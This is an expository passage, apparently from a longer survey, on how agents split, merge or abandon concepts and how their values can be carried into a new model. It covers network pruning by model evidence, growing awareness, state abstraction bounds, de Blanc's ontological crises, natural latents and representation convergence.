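Researchers have also used model reduction to remove weights and units from artificial neural networks. Marković, Friston and Kiebel (2023), in *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction*, worked with Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Suppose a weight's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its posterior has mean μ and variance σ². Fixing the weight at zero changes the log evidence by

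−½ × (ln σ² + μ² / σ²)

A weight with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores +1.5, which favours removing it. One with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores about −10, which favours keeping it.

Marković and colleagues combined this score with an estimate of how many weights each layer needs, and alternated pruning with further training over fifty rounds. The method removed a large share of the weights in most of the networks they tried, and the pruned networks classified images about as accurately as the unpruned ones. A rival method, which encouraged sparseness through a more elaborate prior, effectively deleted two whole features from the first layer of one network.

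Removing a whole unit is closer to removing a concept, since some units respond to recognisable patterns. Wright, Igel and Selvan (2024), in *BMRS*, attached a random multiplier to the output of each unit or image filter, and removed the unit if the evidence was at least as high with the multiplier fixed near zero. This gives a natural stopping point, with no threshold to tune. The results varied:

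| Network and image set | Parameters removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 49% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Small image network, clothing | 88% | 89.2% | 77.9% |
| Vision transformer, 200 kinds of object | 47% | 63.1% | 65.0% |

The 11-point fall shows that removing only what the evidence marks as dispensable can still hurt performance. This may be because the method scores each unit separately, so two units that can replace each other may both look unnecessary. The evidence is also approximate. *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to prune networks using model evidence needed approximations too.

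Networks can often lose many of their weights without performing worse, regardless of the pruning method. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that both Bayesian and ordinary versions of VGG11, an image network, performed as well as the originals until about 90% of their weights were gone.

In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate pruning step by inferring whether each weight is zero along with its value. Their method draws many samples of the whole network, each with some weights at exactly zero, so it can represent uncertainty about which weights to remove. An agent that treated its concepts this way would not have to commit to one early merge.

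All these studies measured performance on images, and none examined what a network valued. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare cases, because a network could lose a distinction that matters in one image in a thousand and its score would barely change.

### The proposed link to sleep

An animal can't easily refit its model of the world from scratch, so a method that simplifies a model without new data is an appealing account of what brains do offline. Friston and colleagues suggest sleep as an example, citing Tononi and Cirelli's proposal that sleep weakens or removes synaptic connections. Da Costa and colleagues make a similar comparison in their 2020 synthesis, and Smith and colleagues interpret the removal of unused concepts as the decay of unused synapses.

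These papers support their claims with simulations. An earlier version of the three-ball game, from 2017, included agents that applied model reduction after each round of feedback. Simplifying their models this way, without new observations, helped them learn the rule more efficiently. According to Da Costa and colleagues, it also kept them from becoming overconfident. But the researchers had restricted the agents to a class of models that suited the game, and an animal could not count on having such a restriction.

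For the idea to apply to brains, synapses would also need a way to make the comparison. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes a rule by Tazawa and Isomura that performs Bayesian model selection by changing connections based on their own activity. Their rule makes the mechanism more plausible, but doesn't show that brains use it.

The same paper's method, noise-prune, removes connections from a network while trying to preserve its dynamics, and never calculates model evidence. The loss of synapses during sleep would therefore not by itself show that a brain was comparing models. A stronger test would be whether the synapses that disappear are the ones whose removal raises the evidence, and not simply the weakest. If sleep instead weakened every synapse by the same proportion, their relative strengths would stay the same, and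 there would be little reason to say that concepts had been merged or removed.

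## Calculating what a value becomes after a split, merge or removal

After an agent changes its concepts, it needs values for the new ones. It can learn them from experience or try to calculate them from the old values. How much the old values help depends on the kind of change.

### Dividing a value between two parts

In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in which values attach to propositions, such as "this berry is red". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that an agent can value any proposition it can meaningfully entertain, including propositions about its own actions. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, defines the desirability of a proposition A as

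des(A) = value(A) / prob(A)

Here value(A) is a total: the utility of every way A could be true, weighted by its probability. If A divides into two parts that exclude each other, the parts' totals add up to A's total, and their probabilities add up to A's probability. An averaging rule follows. Writing V for desirability and B for some further property,

V(A) = P(B | A) × V(A and B) + P(not B | A) × V(A and not B)

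A concept's value is therefore the average of its parts' values, weighted by their shares. Three quarters of the berry agent's red berries were glossy and worth 12, and a quarter were matte and worth 4, so red berries were worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10.

Working backwards from a concept's value to the values of its parts is harder. Suppose an agent values a concept at 10 and then splits it into parts that cover 70% and 30% of cases. The parts could both be worth 10, or they could be worth 16 and −4, because 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × (−4) = 10. The old value rules out most pairs, such as 12 and 12, but leaves infinitely many. Once the agent learns what one part is worth, it can calculate the other.

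It can narrow the range further if it knows the best and worst possible rewards. A berry's reward is between −8 and 12, so a value of 16 is impossible. With an old average of 10, the larger part must be worth at least 9.1 and the smaller at least 5.3. If the old average had been 2, the smaller part could be worth anything from −8 to 12. A concept with a middling value can therefore include a very bad part, but one valued near the top of the scale can include one only if that part is rare.

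### When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities

The averaging rule relates the values an agent holds at one moment. Using it to calculate values after a split assumes that the old concept's value should stay the same when the agent starts to distinguish its parts. Philosophers and economists debate a similar assumption about probabilities in work on "growing awareness". Awareness grows by refinement when an agent divides possibilities it already considered, as in a split, and by expansion when it adds possibilities outside them, as when the berry agent creates "white berry".

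The philosopher Richard Bradley defends the assumption for refinement. In a passage that *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* quotes, he argues that finding a category too broad is not in itself a reason to change one's view of it. For expansion, he holds that an agent should keep its old relative beliefs and preferences.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) derives similar rules for probabilities from axioms about choice. It defines a state of the world as a list of the consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, five new states are added to the original four, making nine. If it discovers a third act instead, each original state divides in two, making eight.

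When new states appear, the agent lowers the probabilities of the old states by the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same. When an old state splits, the probabilities of its parts sum to its original probability. The restaurant process also keeps ratios fixed. After six red berries and three blue ones, it assigns a tenth of the probability to a new kind, and red remains twice as probable as blue.

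Expansion affects values differently from a split. Creating a concept can change the value of a broader one without changing the values of the other concepts within it. Before the agent considered white berries, an unseen berry was worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 2, or about 7.3. If white berries have a probability of 0.1 and a value of −8, an unseen berry is now worth 5.8, while red and blue berries keep their values.

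Other models let the probabilities change even in a pure split. Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with one by Ahn and Ergin, in which the parts of an event can together receive more or less probability than the whole had. If noticing gloss raised the agent's probability of meeting a red berry from 2/3 to 3/4, the value of an unseen berry would rise from 7.3 to 8 only because the agent had described red berries in more detail.

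All these theories are mainly about belief. Karni and Vierø assume that an agent's ranking of lotteries over consequences does not depend on which acts it is considering, which keeps its tastes fixed. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, also take an agent's basic values as given. The theories can therefore explain how the value of a concept shifts when beliefs shift, but not how much utility to give a new kind of thing that the agent values for its own sake.

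### Problems with keeping the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational agents do not always keep the ratios fixed. In one example, someone is deciding whether to see a foreign film, which could be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to them that the language might be easy or difficult. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and will have chosen something easy. Because they associate easy language with thrillers, they now think a thriller is more likely than they did before.

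Suppose this person would get 8 units of enjoyment from a thriller and 2 from a comedy. If they first thought the two equally likely, going to the cinema was worth 5. If drawing a new distinction then leads them to give a thriller a probability of 0.7, going is worth 6.2, although they enjoy each genre as much as before.

A defender of fixed ratios could say that the person first becomes aware of the distinction without changing any ratio, and then revises their beliefs in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt this revision, since the person has received no new evidence. On either account, the value of the outing changes, and the old probabilities do not determine by how much.

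*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* describes a different problem, which occurs when an agent has two concepts that it believes cover the same cases. Someone staying in a flat hears singing in the shower. They believe that only a landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there, and that each is equally likely to be the singer. "Bob" and "a tenant" therefore both have a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to them that there might be another tenant. If the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep the same ratio, the other tenant has zero probability of being the singer.

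Relaxing the rule so that "a tenant" becomes more likely than "the landlord" seems reasonable here, but the paper gives a second case with the same structure. Someone thinks the tails side of a ten pence coin always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of tails should stay at one half, and the probability of a lion should fall. The agent needs to know something about flats and coins to tell which concept should keep its old probability.

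Values can conflict in the same way. Suppose the berry agent has found red berries only by the stream, and no other berries there, so it values both "red berry" and "streamside berry" at 10. It then learns that white berries also grow there. Their color suggests that "red berry" should keep its value, since they fall outside it, while their location suggests that "streamside berry" should keep its value and apply to them too. By the averaging rule, both values can stay at 10 only if white berries are also worth 10 or never turn up. If the agent valued streamside berries only because they were red, "red berry" should keep its value, but the agent can't tell from the two stored values whether that was the reason.

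### Pooling two values

An agent that merges two concepts can usually calculate the new value exactly. If one concept covers 10 cases with an average reward of +6 and the other covers 5 cases with an average of −3, the total reward is 45 over 15 cases, and the merged value is +3.

The agent cannot reverse this calculation, because other combinations, such as ten cases at 0 and five at +9, or fifteen at +3, also average +3. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) states that abstraction "inherently discards information". If the agent kept only each kind's count and the merged average, it would value both kinds at +3 when it separated them again. The harmful kind's value would fall below zero only after six more rewards of −3.

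Pooling by counts also assumes that the agent will keep meeting the two kinds in the same proportions. If it moved somewhere with twice as many of the harmful kind as of the good kind, the merged concept's true value would be 0. The agent would have to relearn this average from rewards, whereas with separate concepts it could have adjusted as soon as it noticed the new proportions.

### How much reward a merge can cost

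Researchers who study learning from reward call this kind of merging "state abstraction". They usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

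In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman compared five conditions under which an agent might merge states. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the results:

| What the merged states have in common | Is the best plan in the merged model also best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes |
| Optimal Q-values | Yes |
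| Best action and its value | Yes |
| Best action only | Not always |

Sharing a best action is not enough to justify merging two states. Suppose an agent should pick from either of two bushes whenever it reaches one, but one bush is worth 10 and the other is worth 1. If the agent merges them, it will still pick from whichever bush it reaches. But at a fork, both paths will seem to lead to the same place, so it will take the shorter one even if that leads to the bush worth 1.

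Real states seldom match exactly, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculate what an agent can lose by merging states that are only similar. They scale rewards to run from 0 to 1. If the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, then from any starting state

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The loss is the difference between the best possible total reward and what the agent gets by following the merged model's best plan in the original environment. If the agent instead merges states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε, the bound is

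loss ≤ (2ε + 2γε(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of original states. Both bounds are zero when ε is zero.

The guarantees are weak for agents that give distant rewards a lot of weight. No agent can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so a bound above that adds no information. When γ is 0.95, the maximum loss is 20, and the bound based on Q-values is below 20 only if ε is less than 0.025. With 100 states, the bound based on rewards and transitions is below 20 only if they match to within about 0.000013.

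Abel and colleagues also merged states by Q-value in five simulated environments. One was a grid of ten rows and four columns, with rewards only at the top. All cells in a row had the same Q-values, so the agent could merge the 40 states into 10 without performing worse. In a taxi task, merging did not hurt performance until ε reached about 0.025, after which performance fell sharply. The researchers attribute this drop to the task having a goal, because the agent gets no reward once it merges states it must tell apart to reach that goal. In a randomly generated environment with many nearly optimal plans, performance declined smoothly.

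The tests of model evidence in the previous section do not provide this guarantee, because they do not limit how far the merged states' values can differ. When the berry agent modelled only gloss, the evidence favoured merging streamside berries, worth 8, with hilltop berries, worth −4. Those values differ by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for an agent that ignores the future, the bound is then 1.2, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The actual loss would be smaller, because the merged value is 2 and the agent would eat hilltop berries it should have left alone, losing 4 units each time, or 0.2 on the same scale.

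If the reward function includes everything the agent cares about, these bounds cover its goals as well as its reward predictions. If the agent liked streamside berries just because they grow by a stream, that preference would count as a difference in reward, and the agent could merge the two kinds of berries only with a known loss of reward.

### Translating a utility function into a new model

When the agent switches from sorting berries by colour to sorting them by bush, it replaces its old categories instead of merging or splitting them. Suppose it valued red berries at 10 and blue ones at 2 for their own sake, and that 80% of streamside berries are red and the rest are blue. It could then value streamside berries at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The same calculation would predict taste poorly, because taste depends on the bush, so the agent should relearn taste by eating the berries.

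Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* generalises this calculation to cases where nobody has supplied the 80%. The paper considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table of probabilities, T, gives the next state, and another table, A, gives what the agent will observe in each state. The method looks for a map, φ, that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The new utility is then an average of the old utilities:

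U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U_old(s)

To find φ, the method also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. Starting from a state in the new model, one translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction:

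φ⁻¹ T_old φ ≈ T_new

The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations for corresponding states. The method measures every mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence. It compares only the structure of the models and ignores the names of the states, so if the two models have identical structures, φ should match them state for state.

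De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program started with random maps between the two corridors and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched the ends exactly, so the goal carried over with a utility of 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else.

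The published map also shows what would happen to goals not covered in the paper. Here each goal gives one old cell a utility of 1 and the others 0.

| Old goal | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that wanted to stand in the second cell will still go there, but it will now value the middle cell about half as much. Whether that is right depends on what the original goal was. If it was to stand one step from the left end, the middle cell should be worth nothing, but if it was to stand a third of the way along, the right place is now between the second and third cells. The old utility function is the same in both cases, so no method that starts from it can distinguish them. A goal of standing anywhere but the ends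 would carry over almost exactly, because the middle cell's two figures add up to 0.999.

Repeated changes can weaken a goal. If the agent decided that the corridor had four cells after all and translated its utilities back, the goal on the second cell would have a utility of 0.851 there and 0.142 on the third cell. The goal at the right end would be almost unchanged.

### When nothing in the new model matches

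Suppose an agent believes that a ghost haunts a wood and that the ghost has a 0.7 probability of being content each night. The ghost's mood has no effect on anything the agent can observe. The agent assigns utility 1 to the ghost being content and 0 to it being unhappy. The agent then adopts a model without ghosts, in which the wood at night has only one state.

The map must give that state a probability for each of the ghost's two moods. The best choice is 0.7 and 0.3, which reproduces the old model's forecast exactly. The wood therefore gets a utility of 0.7. The method returns a number because the probabilities for each new state must sum to 1, with no option for "none of these". Any new state's utility is therefore a weighted average of old utilities, even when the match is poor.

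In this case the number is harmless because it is the same whatever the agent does, so the goal no longer affects its choices. But the search would find a perfect fit, with no sign that the concept the agent cared about had disappeared. A round trip from the old model to the new one and back would reveal the loss, because a content ghost and an unhappy one would both come back as 70% content. Work on natural latents also concerns whether an old concept can be recovered from a new model.

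The result is less harmless if something unrelated plays the same part in the new model. Suppose the agent believed that a content ghost usually makes for a quiet night and an unhappy ghost for a noisy one. It then learns that there is no ghost and that calm or windy weather explains the noise, with all the probabilities unchanged. The two models have the same structure, so the map turns "content ghost" into "calm weather", and the agent would now want calm weather instead of a content ghost. Someone who thinks the agent only ever cared about quiet nights might accept this, but someone who thinks it cared about the ghost would say that its goal no longer refers to anything.

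An agent could also decline to translate such a goal. Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, counts withdrawing or suspending an opinion as a way of changing one's mind. Allowing this for values would require adding a "no match" option to the map and deciding how the agent should act when a goal has no match.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, defined only for one class of models and computationally intractable for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and De Blanc doesn't settle how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. The search for a map also found several local optima, so a run that ended at a worse one could have given the agent different utilities. De Blanc considers agents whose goals concern the world and excludes goals defined on percepts, which avoid the translation problem. The paper also includes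 a recommendation to find out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

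## When an old concept can be recovered from a new model

De Blanc's method assigns utilities in a new model even when the thing the agent cared about no longer appears there. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which an agent can be sure that an old concept is still recoverable. They start from a problem they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with very different internal structures. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Alice may care about the die's bias, but it is not obvious that anything in Bob's network corresponds to it.

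### Mediation and redundancy

Take two parts of what an agent observes, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. The variable mediates between the parts if it explains all the dependence between them. Once the agent knows Λ, neither part tells it anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The variable is redundant if the agent can work it out from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

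Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it is redundant across the parts of a system and mediates between them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is redundant because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature. It mediates because, once the agent knows it, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour. But it may not mediate between the patches, since they could also share the same lighting.

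Suppose every bush in the berry agent's wood bears either all sweet berries or all bitter ones, and the two halves of a bush have nothing else in common. Then whether a bush's berries are sweet is a natural latent over its left and right halves.

### Why the new model must determine the old concept

Suppose the agent learns about soil and starts sorting bushes by five soil types instead. Its predictions about the two halves of a bush stay the same, and soil type mediates between the halves.

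The agent can infer whether a bush is sweet or bitter from its soil, because each soil type produces only one kind. If chalk produced both, some chalk bushes would be sweet on the left and bitter on the right, since the two halves are independent once the agent knows the soil. Both models rule out such bushes. The same argument works for any redundant concept and any new variable that mediates.

Conversely, a concept that mediates and is recoverable from every possible new model that meets these conditions must be a natural latent. A new model could use the left half of the bush as its latent variable. That half mediates trivially, because someone who knows it can learn nothing more about it from the right half. To be recoverable from this model, the old concept must be readable from the left half alone. Another model could use the right half, so the concept must be readable from that too,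 which makes it redundant. This is a worst-case result, and a concept that isn't redundant may still be recoverable from the particular model an agent adopts.

### The coin example

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, which they measure in bits. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the average uncertainty about the concept that remains after seeing one part, where a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how much dependence between the parts the new variable leaves unexplained. With two parts, the uncertainty about the old concept, given the new variable, is at most

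ε_med + 2ε_red

In their example, Carol starts out considering every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The median of the first batch represents the old concept, and the coin's bias is the new variable.

The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once Carol knows it. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. The two differ mainly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where each median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails. That range covers about 6% of the possible biases, which suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits about the first batch's median, given the second batch. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits, so by the theorem,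 the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately tightens this bound to 0.058 bits, since the first batch determines its own median exactly. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

An uncertainty of 0.12 bits means that an agent guessing the more likely answer will be wrong at most 6% of the time. Even this error rate can be too high if the errors fall on rare cases that matter a great deal. If one bush in a thousand is deadly, the concept "deadly bush" carries only 0.011 bits, so a new model could lose it completely and still be well within a tolerance of 0.12 bits.

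### Recomputing a value

If a utility depends only on a natural latent, an agent can recompute it in any later model that meets the theorem's conditions. Suppose the berry agent valued sweet bushes at 10 and bitter ones at 2, for their own sake. If bushes on chalk and clay are sweet and the rest are bitter, chalk and clay bushes now get 10 and the other three types get 2. Each new state corresponds to exactly one old state, so the agent doesn't need de Blanc's method of averaging old utilities.

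The theorem guarantees that this correspondence exists, but the agent still has to find it. It can do so by using the new model to simulate half a bush on each soil, then applying the old test for sweetness. This requires keeping the old test after the agent stops using the concept.

The old concept is trivial to recover after a split, since every glossy red berry is still red. After a merge, the guarantee usually no longer holds. If the agent replaced "sweet bush" and "bitter bush" with a single concept, "bush", that concept could not explain why the two halves always match. The theorem is most useful for abandonment, where no single new concept resembles the old one.

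Even if an agent can recover an old concept exactly, that may not settle what it should want. Suppose the noise at either end of the haunted wood revealed the ghost's mood exactly, and the noises at the two ends had nothing else in common. The mood would then be a natural latent, and the agent could recompute its utility from the weather without error. But it would end up wanting calm weather instead of a content ghost.

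### When predictions change

The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two parts, though they can disagree about everything else. This assumption may not hold when agents revise their concepts, since they often do so because old predictions have failed. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist could use natural latents to build concepts that will survive later theories, as the concepts of Newtonian gravity survive within general relativity. This requires the old theory to have predicted the relevant parts of the world correctly.

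But if predictions about those parts change even slightly, the guarantee can fail badly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents watching a channel that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message and the second agent's is empty. If the second agent saw 50 bits in a row arrive intact, it would consider both views about equally likely. After a few more intact bits, it would have a completely different natural latent.

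The post also gives a bound for latents built in a particular way, but the bound loosens as the number of parts grows. Some readers doubted that stability was desirable, since a single decisive experiment can rightly overturn a theory's concepts. A small amount of evidence can therefore cause an ontological crisis for an agent whose values depend on those concepts.

*A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* replaces the assumption of shared probabilities with one of shared data. Its learners look for the shortest programs that reproduce their observations. If both find summaries that meet versions of the two conditions over the same data, a short program can convert either summary into the other. The post applies this to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for another. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by strength, the customer might point at a blue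 drink and get a pink one.

This version seems better suited to an agent revising its own model, because the agent can describe its old records with both models. But the old concept must still belong to a near-shortest description of all the data, including the observations that prompted the revision. The two learners must also already agree on what counts as one drink, an assumption the post calls its "most egregious simplification".

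### Concepts that are not natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also requires agreement on how to divide the data. For example, a die's bias is an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, because each batch is enough to estimate the bias well. It is not one over single rolls, because a single roll reveals little about the bias. Someone who divides the data differently may therefore find a different natural latent or none.

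Exact natural latents are very rare. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), one exists only when two older measures of what two variables have in common are equal, and for most distributions they are not. The first measure is the most information that both variables determine exactly, and the second is the least information that explains all the dependence between them. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) gives the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room, where the intended latent is "what's in the room" and one percent of noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent.

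A good approximation is still possible despite such noise if each part contains enough data. Suppose sweet and bitter bushes are equally common, but 1% of berries have the wrong taste for their bush. If each half of the data contains one berry, either half alone leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the bush. With five berries in each half, this falls below 0.0001 bits.

More data will not help with every value. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one commenter points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors cannot determine, such as the happiness of someone who vanished years ago. The theorem also does not cover a value attached to a detail that no other part of the data reveals, such as the gloss of one particular berry.

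A reviewer of the post about the bar points out that the theory also doesn't account for how an agent's preferences influence its concepts. Two agents could therefore share every natural latent and still sort the same berries differently because only one can digest the bitter ones.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the parts, but an agent's concepts usually vary in breadth. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers whole systems of concepts. Each concept has a scope, the set of observations it helps explain. To answer a question about some observations, an agent reads every concept whose scope includes any of them. The best model minimizes this reading for every question.

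In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example in which a coin toss picks animals or tools as the topic of three words. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A model that stores each word separately needs 2 bits per word, so it uses 4 bits to answer a question about two words. The two words contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. Another model stores the topic once, with all three words as its scope, and adds one bit for each word, so it answers the same question with 3 bits.

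If two models both reach the minimum for every question, then any concept in one model, together with all the broader concepts that include its observations, determines the corresponding group of concepts in the other model. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which the models have just one shared concept.

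An agent may need both a new model's code and the topic to recover what it valued under an old model. Suppose one model codes "cat" and "hammer" as 0 and the other two words as 1, while a second model codes "cat" and "saw" as 0. Both models reach the minimum. An agent that valued whatever the first model coded as 0 could not identify it from the second model's code alone, but could from the code and the topic together.

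A perfect score requires every observation in a concept's scope to reveal that concept exactly. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers looser conditions. If concepts have clearly different scopes, they should still match approximately one to one between two models. Otherwise, it may take a small set of concepts in one model to determine a single concept in the other. For example, two models might divide a random walk into intervals at different points, so each variable in one depends on several in the other. An agent's value for one old concept would then become a function of several new ones. Eisenstat wants less artificial examples to show how widely these results apply.

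Kirchner also tried the score on features from small neural networks. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few features, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. When the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first, the autoencoder did worse than a simpler method because it split this one variable into many yes-or-no features. Kirchner did not test whether two models with good scores agree on their concepts, which is what matters for carrying values over.

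### Whether trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. They also cite 2024 work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when their designs and training data differ.

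Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models the same inputs and comparing their activations. One measure, neighbour overlap, counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards.

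Some of the apparent convergence may be an artefact of measurement. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance similarity. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this largely removed the rise in CKA with model size, but neighbour overlap still rose. The representations of larger models were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the rise in CKA may have disappeared because of how the correction treats scores that are the maximum over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

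High similarity between two networks' representations does not show that the networks have learned the same concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones, so a shared architecture can produce high scores without learning. The trained models agreed most in the stages that process the input, before they settle on an answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying how a model uses its representations in a task.

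Agreement about neighbours could still help values carry over to similar cases. If two networks both place white berries nearest to blue ones, an agent that copies the nearest concept's value will give white berries the blue berries' value in either network. For something unlike any familiar berry, the value may depend on larger distances, where the evidence for agreement is weaker. The choice of test inputs also matters, because two models can have the same structure on one set of inputs and different structures elsewhere (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, 2026). Two networks that agree about every berry in the wood might therefore extend the same values differently to fruit from another continent.

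## Arguments about what agents do when their concepts fail

An agent that can recover an old concept still has to decide whether to keep valuing it, as the example of the ghost's mood in the haunted wood showed. Several writers, most of them concerned with AI safety, have argued about what an agent should or would do with a goal whose concepts have failed. They rely largely on thought experiments, so it helps to ask what observations would lead us to accept or reject each position.

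De Blanc named the problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* opens with the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not refer to atoms at all.

In December 2012 Wei Dai applied the idea to people in *Ontological crisis in humans*. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes coins as input, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes. Dai thinks people's everyday models resemble the robot's. In these models the self, other people and inert matter are basic,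 and pain is roughly a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels.

Some readers saw no crisis, since nobody has trouble eating apples after learning that they consist of atoms. Others pointed to disputes over questions such as when a fetus can feel pain. Dai doubted that losing faith in God is a severe case, because the new model is just the old one with no gods in it. But one reader suggested that losing a single concept could have large effects. Suppose someone puts avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. If almost every choice has some small chance of affecting whether God is displeased, their other preferences will hardly ever affect what they choose until they stop believing in God, after which those preferences will determine all their choices.

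Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the problem further in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the website Arbital. It considers an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmers can define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or where in the agent's model to find it. Yudkowsky expects the trouble to start long before the agent discovers new physics, because the agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond first. Ordinary splits and merges of concepts could therefore be enough to cause the problem.

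### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the claim that people's values depend on latent variables. The problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to those variables, and what "correspond" means. "Tree" probably corresponds to something, because an observer can learn about other trees by examining one, and even an alien could discover that pattern. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably correspond to nothing.

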